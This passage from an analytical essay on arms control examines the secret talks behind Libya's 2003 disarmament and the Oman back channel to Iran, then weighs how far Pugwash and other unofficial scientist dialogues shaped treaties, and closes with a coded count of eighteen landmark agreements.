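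The first meeting, in Geneva in mid-April, was nearly discovered when Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, walked into the hotel dining room where Kappes and Allen were waiting for breakfast. Allen had to run to steer the Libyans to another floor. Kusa conceded that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but he wanted a gesture of good faith in return for disarming and said nothing about inspections. Kappes replied that Libya would get nothing until the Americans had checked. Meetings in May and August made no progress on this point.

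In early September Gaddafi received Kappes and Allen in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He shouted for about a quarter of an hour, as someone had warned Kappes he would, and then said that he wanted to "clean the file". He still denied having the weapons and ruled out inspections, but said he might allow "visits" by experts.

### The ship and the expert visits

That autumn, American and British spies inside Khan's network learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With German and Italian help, they had the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto on 3 October. Five containers labelled as used machine parts held thousands of centrifuge components.

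On 7 October British intelligence confronted Kusa with the evidence. The Libyans said that people unaware of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. If that is true, secrecy had caused the same kind of trouble as in 1971, when Semenov and Smith nearly negotiated a deal that Kissinger was already negotiating. Secrecy almost caused trouble in Washington too. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, knew about the ship but not about the talks, and he planned a press conference to celebrate the seizure until George Tenet, the CIA director, stopped him.

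Libya now agreed to let in a team of American and British experts, who stayed from 19 to 29 October. The Libyan scientists they met talked about missiles and chemical weapons but concealed much of the nuclear programme. Nobody had told the scientists who the visitors were or on whose authority they had come, and some suspected that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. On 20 November, at a hotel in the English Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a personal message from Bush and a recording of Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear programme discussing its purchases.

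During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted having a nuclear weapons programme and about 25 tons of mustard agent, and they gave up warhead designs they had bought from Khan. Soon after the announcement, the Arms Control Association quoted a senior intelligence official praising the extraordinary access Libya had given the two teams. Tobey's later account of the October visit is much less favourable.

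Officials who could make policy joined only at the end. On 16 December Robert Joseph of the National Security Council staff met the Libyans in London. His instructions amounted to "Don't screw it up". The Libyans brought a draft statement that didn't mention any banned weapons. After six hours they agreed to name each category of weapon and to let everything be removed. Blair then telephoned Gaddafi, who feared that he would look weak and be attacked once he had confessed. Blair promised that a clear statement would get a positive response. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister read out the statement, and Gaddafi endorsed it in one written sentence.

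Tenet had told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the opening only in September. Joseph believes that the final negotiations succeeded because the State and Defense Departments didn't know about his trip to London. The United States and Britain also hid the talks from Israel and from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. A committee of the Israeli parliament later complained that the two countries had concealed both their discoveries about the Libyan programme and the negotiations to end it. Pauly thinks keeping Israel out helped, because Israel might have demanded humiliating terms or even bombed Libya.

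### What moved Gaddafi?

The Libyans had handed over their most sensitive secrets by 12 December 2003, the day before American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq. These dates don't support what Vice President Dick Cheney said repeatedly during the 2004 election campaign, that Gaddafi gave in five days after the capture. Pauly finds that the capture nearly undid the deal, because Gaddafi tried to postpone the announcement and wanted assurances that he wouldn't be next.

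The invasion of Iraq itself is harder to dismiss. Saif and Kusa approached MI6 just before it began, and Kappes thought the Libyans were deeply impressed by how quickly a small American force had toppled the Taliban in Afghanistan. But Libya had been exploring a deal since 1999, before either war. The invasion also gave Gaddafi a reason not to confess. Washington had justified it by accusing Saddam of having banned weapons, and Gaddafi told his foreign minister that the Americans and British would "laugh at us and document that we have WMD". Libya went on importing centrifuge parts for months after Saddam fell.

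Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that decades of sanctions had finally worked, noting that Libya had approached the Clinton administration in the late 1990s hoping to end its isolation. By 2003 the country produced half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. At the London meeting in December, the Libyans tried to discuss lifting sanctions before anything else. But hardship alone had not made Libya disarm. It had revived its nuclear programme in 1995, under UN sanctions, and it bought Khan's centrifuge plant after those were suspended but while American sanctions still applied.

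The interception of the *BBC China* seems to explain why Libya stopped lying, though not why it came forward, since Saif and Kusa had approached the British more than six months earlier. The first expert visit began less than two weeks after MI6 showed Kusa the evidence, and after the Libyans heard the recording in November, they told the experts much more. Official inquiries in the United States and Britain both treated the seizure as important. Saif later gave a further reason, saying that the two governments' choice to keep the seizure quiet, instead of using it to humiliate Libya, convinced his father that they were not looking for an excuse to attack. Pauly builds on this to argue that threats worked only once Gaddafi believed that disarming would protect him.

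Sanctions probably best explain why Libya kept returning to negotiations, and the interception explains why it confessed in the autumn of 2003. The Iraq war's effect is less certain, because the war made disarming more attractive but admitting to the weapons more dangerous. Evidence for the Libyan side comes largely from what Gaddafi's son and a few officials said afterwards, and nobody knows what became of the government's records.

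Gaddafi turned out to have kept several hundred chemical munitions. In 2011 the United States and Britain helped overthrow him, although Britain had promised in writing in 2006 not to use force against Libya.

### Oman brings Iran and the United States together

The United States and Iran had not had diplomatic relations since 1980. From 2006, the United States, Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia tried together to get Iran to restrict its uranium enrichment. President Barack Obama wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in 2009, but nothing came of it.

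Oman offered the United States and Iran another route for talks. It had good relations with both governments, and Jones points out in *Oman’s quiet diplomacy and Iran* that it did not fear Iran, as some other Arab governments did. Its ruler, Sultan Qaboos, helped free three American hikers whom Iran had arrested in 2009. According to the American account in the Associated Press's *How the Iran deal happened*, he then offered to mediate between the two governments.

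The fullest Iranian account comes from Ali Akbar Salehi, who was foreign minister at the time, in an August 2015 interview with the newspaper *Iran*. MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, published it in English. Salehi says that an Omani official gave one of his deputies a handwritten note saying the Americans were ready to negotiate. Salehi didn't know who had written it and ignored it. A month or two later, the head of Iran's tanker company returned from a business trip to Oman with the same message, from an adviser to the sultan named Salem al-Ismaily. This time Salehi wrote down four demands, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium, and the tanker executive took them to Oman. The answer was encouraging, so Salehi asked for a formal letter to show Khamenei.

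Khamenei didn't trust the Americans, but he agreed to talks as long as they covered only the nuclear programme and didn't become talks for their own sake. Salehi then had to win over Saeed Jalili, who ran Iran's national security council and also led its delegation to the six-power talks. Iran's chief negotiator therefore knew about the back channel, unlike Gerard Smith, who hadn't known about the one in 1971.

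Each side tends to say the other was the one that wanted to talk. Salehi has said since 2014 that the Americans started the talks. Abbas Araghchi, another Iranian negotiator, said in remarks reported by the Washington Institute that John Kerry was already sending messages through Oman when he was a senator. Kerry did visit Oman unannounced in those years, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The Omanis may have told each government that the other was keener than it was. By Salehi's account, the Americans told the Iranian delegation at the first meeting, in Muscat in 2012, that they had thought Oman was joking.

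Salehi says that Burns, by then deputy secretary of state, led the Americans at that meeting, but he is probably wrong. In Al-Monitor's *Salehi interview conveys new details of secret backchannel* (2015), American sources say that the contacts of 2011 and 2012 were preparatory and involved two less senior officials, Puneet Talwar of the White House and Jake Sullivan, then an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. Burns dates the direct talks he led to March 2013. In between, the Americans asked to wait until after their presidential election in November 2012. Salehi said this delay and the earlier quarrels in Tehran wasted a real opportunity.

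### The meeting in March 2013

The six powers and Iran made little headway when they met in Almaty, Kazakhstan, on 26 and 27 February 2013. The Iranians didn't want to meet the Americans alone there in case it leaked. Al-Monitor later reported that two members of the American delegation, Talwar and Robert Einhorn, then flew secretly from Almaty to Oman, where they met Burns and Sullivan, who was now Vice President Joe Biden's national security adviser.

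American officials told the Associated Press that they only wanted to find out whether the two countries could hold bilateral talks. They also raised Syria, the Strait of Hormuz and missing or detained Americans with the Iranians, despite Khamenei's condition that the talks stick to the nuclear issue. Burns recalls in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016) that the Iranians were very cautious and seemed to have no authority to do more than explore.

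Salehi's account is much more definite. His envoy, Ali Asghar Khaji, insisted that the Americans recognise enrichment before anything else. After two or three days of talks, Qaboos wrote to Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, that the American representative had recognised it. Salehi said that Obama received the same letter, according to RFE/RL's *Senior Iranian Official Reveals Details About Secret Talks With U.S*.

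The Americans were willing to consider a small enrichment programme under close monitoring, but they never accepted that Iran had a right to one. Both accounts may be honest, since a mediator who wants talks to continue has reason to phrase a conditional offer generously, and Salehi needed a strong letter to show sceptics in Tehran. The interim deal later avoided the question of a right by referring to an enrichment programme that the two sides would define together.

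Salehi was preparing for a third meeting when Khamenei's office told him to stop until after the presidential election in June. Kerry, now secretary of state, flew to Oman in May, officially to promote an arms deal but also to make sure that Oman would continue to mediate.

### Rouhani takes over the channel

Hassan Rouhani won the election after promising to seek relief from sanctions. Salehi says he told Rouhani about the secret talks only after the election, and that Rouhani "could not believe it". Al-Monitor's *Inside the secret US-Iran diplomacy that sealed nuke deal* also concludes that Rouhani apparently had not known about them. So he had committed himself to pursuing a nuclear deal without relying on the secret talks, and would probably have sought one even if they had never taken place.

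The earlier secret meetings saved Rouhani time. Salehi gave him documents from them and urged him to move quickly. Rouhani took office in August, exchanged letters with Obama and put his new foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, in charge of the nuclear talks. Burns and Sullivan held two more secret meetings soon after the inauguration and another two in October, according to the Associated Press. Burns found Zarif's deputies, Araghchi and Majid Takht Ravanchi, tough and professional, and took it as a compliment when one of the Iranians called him a rug merchant. Wendy Sherman, who led the American delegation in the six-power talks, joined the last of the secret meetings.

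American officials said that these four meetings produced much of the interim agreement. The two sides then took their work into the six-power talks in Geneva in November. Burns and Sullivan also went, but the State Department left them off the delegation list, and they stayed at a different hotel and used service lifts to avoid photographers. France rejected the draft at the first of the two November rounds, partly because it wanted stricter terms for a reactor at Arak that could produce plutonium. The parties reached agreement early on 24 November. That night Al-Monitor's *Burns led secret US back channel to Iran* (2013) and the Associated Press disclosed the channel, and American officials confirmed it.

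### Allies who found out late

On 30 September, three days after speaking to Rouhani by telephone, Obama met the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at the White House and told him about the secret talks. Obama mentioned the two meetings held that summer but not the one in March. American officials justified the omission by saying they had promised to inform allies only of substantive discussions. They briefed the other five powers after Obama had told Netanyahu.

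The next day Netanyahu called Rouhani a "wolf in sheep's clothing" at the United Nations, and he later described the emerging agreement as Iran's "deal of the century". The Associated Press suggested that the secrecy might explain some of the tension with Israel and France, but Netanyahu also opposed letting Iran enrich any uranium, and France had specific objections to the text. Burns acknowledged that the secrecy had caused some controversy, but thought that after 35 years of mistrust, public talks would have had almost no chance of getting started. He also remembered the six powers as unusually united.

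### What remained for the open talks

The secret meetings gave the two governments an outline for a temporary bargain. Under the Joint Plan of Action of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, agreed to convert its more highly enriched stock into other forms, and installed no more centrifuges. In return it received about $7 billion in sanctions relief. *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran* (Burns, 2015) singles out the inspections, which included daily access to enrichment sites and monitoring that extended from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. Burns believed the two sides could not have gone straight to a comprehensive agreement, because each first had to see the other keep its word.

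The comprehensive agreement took another 20 months of publicly known negotiations. The parties had to decide how many centrifuges Iran could keep, how much enriched uranium it could store and how to redesign the Arak reactor. Sanctions were just as difficult. Washington had imposed them for reasons including terrorism, missiles and the nuclear programme, and the Iranians feared that it would remove a sanction under one label and restore it under another, so they wanted annexes naming the companies and people who would get relief. Salehi, who had helped start the secret channel, now worked out the technical terms with the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz. The parties agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015.

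The secret channel probably made the interim deal with Iran faster to reach, while Rouhani's election and the sanctions did more to make it possible. A senior American official told Reuters that the secret meetings had been instrumental in achieving the deal, which is plausible given how soon it followed Rouhani's inauguration after years of stalemate. But the channel had existed since 2012 and made little progress until Iran had a president who wanted an agreement and could get the rest of the government behind it. By early 2013, according to Burns, sanctions had also halved both Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency.

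The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and later efforts to revive it failed, according to CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran a day after further talks ended without a deal, according to Vinjamuri's *In Iran, Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy* (2026).

### How the two channels differed

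| | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the channel | Saif al-Islam Gaddafi and Musa Kusa, after a letter from Blair | Disputed: Salehi credits the Americans, while American officials credit the sultan's offer to mediate |
| Who mediated | Britain, which also took part in the negotiations | Oman, which passed messages and hosted meetings |
| How long it lasted | Nine months, following other secret talks from 1999 | More than a year from the first meeting to the interim deal, with pauses for two elections |
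| How it became public | The three governments announced the result themselves | Reporters disclosed it on the night of the interim deal, and American officials confirmed it |

Britain could do more for Libya than Oman could for Iran. Blair could promise a British response and vouch for Bush's, while Qaboos could only report what the Americans had said. But only the United States could lift the sanctions that mattered most to Libya and Iran.

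Neither deal needed the consent of the US Senate. Libya simply made a declaration, and Bush could respond by easing sanctions. Obama made the Iranian agreement on his own authority, partly because he didn't have the votes for a treaty, and suspended American sanctions with waivers that existing laws allowed. Congress had 60 days to review the 2015 agreement, but by then the negotiations had been public for more than a year and a half. The public first learned of the talks with Libya from the announcement that they had succeeded.

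## What did unofficial talks among scientists and former officials contribute?

While Kennedy, Nixon and their Soviet counterparts used private channels, American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons in unofficial "Track II" meetings. Participants and some historians credit these meetings with helping bring about the 1963 test ban and the 1972 ABM Treaty.

Unofficial meetings could affect a treaty by spreading a technical idea, for instance when physicists from one country explain to those from another why a weapon would endanger both. Scientists can also show that a ban can be verified, which removes an argument against the ban. They can suggest an offer without committing any government to it, and the meetings train people who later negotiate officially.

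### Pugwash, Dartmouth and the study group

The best known of these dialogues is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Albert Einstein had also signed it. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018). Conferences followed once or twice a year, which scientists attended by invitation and, at least in theory, as individuals. They argued in private and published a statement afterwards. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation, described it in about 1967 as a channel in which "ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

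By 1962 the conferences had grown to 175 people, which made detailed arguments about weapons difficult. At the 1960 Moscow conference, participants had already proposed a smaller Soviet-American study group on arms control. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975, according to Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996). Kubbig thinks the scientists needed such smaller groups to have any real political effect.

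The Dartmouth Conference was a separate series of meetings between prominent American and Soviet citizens, including scientists, writers and former officials. Norman Cousins, who later carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, helped start it at Dartmouth College in 1960. Its third meeting took place during the Cuban missile crisis, and the series continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Historians have tied Pugwash to the ABM Treaty more closely than they have tied Dartmouth to any particular arms control treaty.

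Several people attended Pugwash before they held high office. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) mentions Henry Kissinger, Walt Rostow and Jerome Wiesner. Rostow and Wiesner went to the Moscow conference shortly before they joined Kennedy's White House. Kissinger also took part in Doty's study group, so he had spent years discussing arms control with Soviet experts before he negotiated with Dobrynin. That experience may have helped him, but he still made his mistake over submarines.

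### Did scientists turn Moscow against missile defences?

In the early 1960s some American scientists concluded that missile defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. Defences would give the other side a reason to build more missiles, and they could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 800 of a country's 1,000 missiles. The remaining 200 could still devastate the attacker, so attacking would be suicidal. But if the attacker could shoot down 200 missiles, it might expect to survive. The same defence would be of little use against all 1,000 missiles, so it mainly helps the country that strikes first.

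The Americans presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964 and pressed it in further meetings that year. They also proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him at a summit in New Jersey. Less than three years later, the Soviets were willing to limit missile defences to the two capitals.

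In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the scientists significantly influenced this change. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) makes a related argument about an American "epistemic community", a network of experts whose specialised knowledge gives them influence over policy. In Adler's account, these experts developed the theory behind arms control, the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union and into the ABM Treaty. His account therefore includes an official route to Moscow, since American negotiators could explain the theory themselves.

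Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checks Evangelista's argument step by step. The evidence is strongest for the claim that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between. Without such meetings, the Soviet scientists would have had to rely mostly on American articles, which discussed missile defence in terms of American interests.

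There is much less evidence that these scientists then persuaded their leaders. They had personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin and the officials responsible for arms control, but there is little record of what the scientists told them. Soviet leaders noticed when a scientist and a military official in their delegation disagreed about missile defences at a 1967 Pugwash conference. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. The Soviet government later used the American argument in its own statements, but Rani points out that it may have done so only to make negotiating easier.

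Even if the scientists persuaded their leaders, the Soviet Union might have signed the treaty without them. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success. They may also have concluded that effective missile defences were impossible, and so had little to give up. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, in which Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. Rani still concludes that Track II can have "very large effects". One reader objected that leaders who already leaned towards a limit would have needed little persuading.

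Governments can also sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty's supporters served the aims of disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Kubbig's claim that the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position" is therefore too strong. The scientists probably made Moscow familiar with the case against missile defences, but there is a roughly even chance that the treaty depended on them.

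### The sealed boxes of 1962

Unofficial talks also produced an idea for resolving the dispute over test ban inspections. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed container of instruments that would record tremors automatically (British Pugwash, 2025). A network of these boxes would make it harder to hide a test and might reduce how often foreign inspectors had to visit.

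The idea reached the top of the Soviet government within months. In his letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev accepted three automatic stations on Soviet territory and said that British scientists had proposed the idea at the Pugwash meeting in London. The letter is unusually direct evidence that a Track II proposal entered a government's negotiating position.

However, the boxes didn't settle the dispute. The Americans saw them as an addition to inspections rather than a replacement, and the two sides still disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Informal contacts may even have made the confusion over numbers worse. By some American accounts, Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, had suggested to the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov that a low Soviet offer could lead to a compromise. An unofficial suggestion is easy to mistake for an official one, as the Soviets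 later did with Garthoff's remark on the flight from Lapland.

The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, so it needed neither boxes nor inspectors. British Pugwash says that the 1962 meeting and later discussions influenced the signing. They may have done so by keeping scientists and officials interested in a ban, but their main technical proposal was for a treaty that also banned underground tests. Public fear of radioactive fallout was probably more important. Even Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, which argues that Western scientists influenced Soviet ones, says the "Ban the Bomb" marches played a major part in bringing about the treaty.

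### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists returned to the verification problem in 1986, this time with equipment. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and wanted the Americans to do the same. The administration opposed a test ban for several reasons, including that it could not adequately verify one.

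On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the two organisations wanted to show that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban, and to collect data to improve estimates of the size of tests.

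*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues) reports that researchers from three American universities set up the first station in eastern Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986. Five days later, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that they had installed about a dozen seismic devices in hills near the city of Semipalatinsk. No Western group had put a monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site before.

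The project was private only on the American side. On 9 July the Soviet leadership accepted the recommendations of a memorandum whose authors included the foreign minister, the defence minister and the minister in charge of making nuclear weapons. The decision, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), instructed the Foreign Ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement and would help carry it out.

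After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the scientists had to switch the stations off during Soviet tests. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists instead set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons each to measure the stations' sensitivity and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region. The stations recorded the explosions, although a 20-ton blast has less than a seven-thousandth of the energy of a 150-kiloton bomb. This didn't prove that the stations would detect every secret test, since a country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern.

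The data also bore on the American accusations. Seismic waves lose less energy under eastern Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger signal there. Analysts who assumed that the two sites were alike would overestimate the size of Soviet tests. American seismologists had argued for years that the accusations were mistaken, and the CIA had already lowered its estimates in early 1986, before the agreement with the NRDC. Amramina and Pilipenko therefore give the project too much credit when they argue, in a Russian-language history of it, that it got stalled negotiations moving partly by showing that the accusations were mistaken.

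Official talks on testing began in November 1987. In August and September 1988, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December. A ban on all tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has never come into force.

The project made it harder to claim that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test site. But in January 1986, four months before the scientists reached their agreement, Gorbachev had publicly offered to accept on-site inspections. Allowing the Americans in was a way to show that he meant it. The project is good evidence of what the Soviet government was willing to accept, but weaker evidence that scientists changed its position.

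Earlier contacts probably made the project easier to arrange. Evgeny Velikhov, who signed for the Soviet Academy, had founded a committee of Soviet scientists that wrote to American physicists in the early 1980s. In their letter, the Soviet scientists recalled that Americans had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the 1960s that missile defences were futile, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*.

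### Who wrote the history, and who chose the delegates?

Much of the history of Pugwash comes from its participants. The historian Lodovica Clavarino notes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Rotblat wrote many of the books. Kraft and colleagues add that many relevant documents are still classified and that informal influence is hard to assess anyway.

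Evangelista reduced this problem by working in Soviet archives, including those of the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry. But one report he describes as particularly valuable is from 1972, in which Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, tried to justify continued government support for it. Although Millionshchikov knew the subject well, he had good reason to exaggerate the group's achievements.

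Testimony from the official negotiators is more persuasive, since they had less to gain from sharing the credit. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that people closely involved in negotiating both the test ban and the ABM Treaty credited Pugwash, but adds that he had not examined a detailed case for its impact. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, are more cautious and refer to the organisation's "modest impact on world politics".

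The choice of Pugwash as the case also limits what the essay can show. A doctoral student who studies arms control agreements asked whether Rani had chosen it because it was one of the most successful dialogues. Rani answered that the essay was meant to show how much Track II can achieve at its best. That is a reasonable aim for someone deciding what to fund, but a best case doesn't show how often Track II makes a difference.

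The Soviet government's control over its delegates makes it harder to tell whether the talks influenced Soviet policy or reflected it. The government chose scientists it considered politically reliable, and officials briefed them before conferences and debriefed them afterwards. A Soviet scientist who spoke in favour of limiting missile defences may therefore have been repeating a view that was already gaining support in Moscow. The public disagreement within the delegation in 1967 suggests that the government didn't dictate everything, but it could also have reflected divisions among officials at home.

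But scientists whom the Soviet government trusted could take an idea straight to decision-makers. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Western scientists could criticise their governments more freely but often found it harder to reach them.

Some Soviet scientists came to oppose missile defences without going to Pugwash. In 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged the leadership to accept limits on them. In Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash*, the interviewer remarks that Sakharov's memoirs show no sign that he knew Artsimovich and Millionshchikov were his allies. Soviet leaders might therefore have heard the argument without Pugwash, though perhaps later and from people they trusted less.

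### What can a forecaster infer from Track II?

Track II talks are of little use for predicting when an agreement will come, because rivals nearly always have some unofficial dialogue. Pugwash held at least one conference every year from 1957 to 1972, including 1963 and 1972, when the governments signed the test ban and the missile agreements, and 1961 and 1965, when they signed nothing comparable.

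Suppose, using invented figures, that unofficial talks take place in 95 percent of the periods that lead to an agreement and in 90 percent of those that don't. Observing such talks should then multiply the odds of an agreement by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes a forecast. The absence of any talks would be more informative, because it would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.10, cutting them in half. The mere existence of expert dialogues between the United States and China on AI should likewise have little effect on a forecast.

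Rani concludes that Pugwash depended on its participants' access to leaders. But Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had good connections for years before the ABM Treaty, so access mostly shows that an idea could reach leaders if they became interested. A sudden improvement in access is better evidence of that interest. When Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Velikhov became one of his advisers, and within about a year American instruments were being installed in Kazakhstan.

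A technical demonstration can reveal even more about a government's intentions if the government has to take a risk to allow it. The Soviet leadership could send scientists to a conference at little risk, but letting foreigners put instruments near its main nuclear test site required approval from the ministries with the most to hide. Even so, the demonstration came four years before the two governments agreed on new verification rules. It also revealed much more about Soviet intentions than American ones, because the Reagan administration still opposed a test ban. A project that both governments had to approve would be a stronger sign of a coming agreement.

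When officials start attending unofficial talks, their presence is a clue that official talks may follow. Soviet officials joined the study group's meeting in December 1967, and seven months later President Johnson announced that the two countries would hold talks on strategic weapons. A single case can't show that such attendance predicts official talks, and Washington had been openly asking for them since early 1967. Outsiders would also have had trouble using this clue because the study group met confidentially, whereas the NRDC project was in the newspapers within a week of the first station going up.

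## How many landmark agreements were preceded by secret or unofficial talks?

Of eighteen landmark arms agreements since 1945, three followed official talks that governments kept secret, and doubtful cases could raise that number to eight. Including private bargaining within known negotiations raises it to about fifteen. Unofficial (Track II) talks on the subject preceded about fourteen of the agreements. Only Libya's 2003 disarmament came from secret talks with no publicly known negotiation alongside them.

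### Which agreements count

These numbers depend heavily on the list. An agreement is on it if it meets four conditions:

- Two or more governments took part, after 1945, and at least one of them was a major military power. That means a permanent member of the UN Security Council: the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France.
- The agreement limited, banned or removed a kind of weapon or a country's weapons programme. Bans on testing weapons or on putting them in a certain place qualify, and so do matching public promises without a treaty.
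- It took effect, or the governments said they would keep to it anyway.
- It was a major agreement in its field.

Whether an agreement is major is a matter of judgement. At least seven others meet every condition except being major: the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, the 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, the 1977 ban on altering the environment as a weapon, the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, the 2002 US-Russian treaty on warheads, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions and the 2013 deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The count excludes the 1993 START II treaty and the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests because they never took effect. SALT II never took effect either, but both governments said they would observe its limits. The two missile agreements of May 1972 count as one, and so do the interim and final deals with Iran.

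The table gives answers to three questions about each agreement. Did officials discuss the limits in talks whose existence their governments concealed? Did a private exchange among only a few negotiators or their superiors settle a central issue during publicly known negotiations? Had private experts already discussed the subject with one another? A yes to the third question doesn't mean that the experts had any influence. A question mark means that the answer is uncertain, and the word before it is the more likely one.

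| Agreement | Hidden official talks | Private exchange settled a central issue | Earlier Track II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No? | Yes? | No? |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No? | No? | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No | Yes? | No? |
| Nonproliferation Treaty, 1968 | No? | Yes | Yes |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | No | Yes | No? |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes |
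| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SALT II, 1979 | No? | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No? | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, 1990 | No | Yes? | Yes |
| START I, 1991 | No | Yes | Yes |
| US and Soviet reciprocal cuts, 1991 | No | No | Yes? |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No | Yes? | Yes |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | No | Yes? | Yes? |
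| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | No | No | Yes? |
| Libya's disarmament, 2003 | Yes | No | No? |
| New START, 2010 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iran nuclear deals, 2013 and 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The counts

| What counts as secret or unofficial | Best count | Range if the doubtful codes all go one way |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden official talks | 3 of 18 (17%) | 3 to 8 (17–44%) |
| Hidden talks, or a private exchange that settled a central issue | 15 of 18 (83%) | 10 to 16 (56–89%) |
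| Track II on the subject | 14 of 18 (78%) | 11 to 18 (61–100%) |
| Any of these | 18 of 18 (100%) | 13 to 18 (72–100%) |

Three of the eighteen agreements qualify if private conversations within known negotiations don't count, and fifteen qualify if they do. If unofficial (Track II) talks also count, all eighteen probably qualify, so the category no longer distinguishes one agreement from another. Two people could therefore look at the same cases and disagree about whether most arms agreements began in secret.

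The public knew of no negotiations on the subject before two of the 18 agreements, Libya's disarmament and the reciprocal cuts of 1991. There were none in 1991, because President George H. W. Bush announced his cuts and invited the Soviets to match them. Before the other 16, newspaper readers could have known that governments were negotiating, although not always who was doing the real bargaining.

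The share also varies by type of agreement. Hidden talks came before two of the three deals to end or freeze one country's programme (Libya and Iran, but not North Korea), and before one of the six arrangements between Washington and Moscow, or three if the doubtful cases are counted. None of the nine agreements among larger groups of countries was clearly preceded by hidden talks, though three are doubtful. With so few cases in each group, these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that governments hide talks mainly when meeting the other side is itself embarrassing. This fits the explanation that secrecy makes it easier to enter talks.

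### Private drafting within larger negotiations

The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent. President Eisenhower publicly invited eleven other governments to negotiate it on 3 May 1958. The Antarctic Sun reports that American diplomats had already been working behind the scenes to prepare those governments for the idea, so it is unclear whether the treaty should count as having been preceded by hidden talks.

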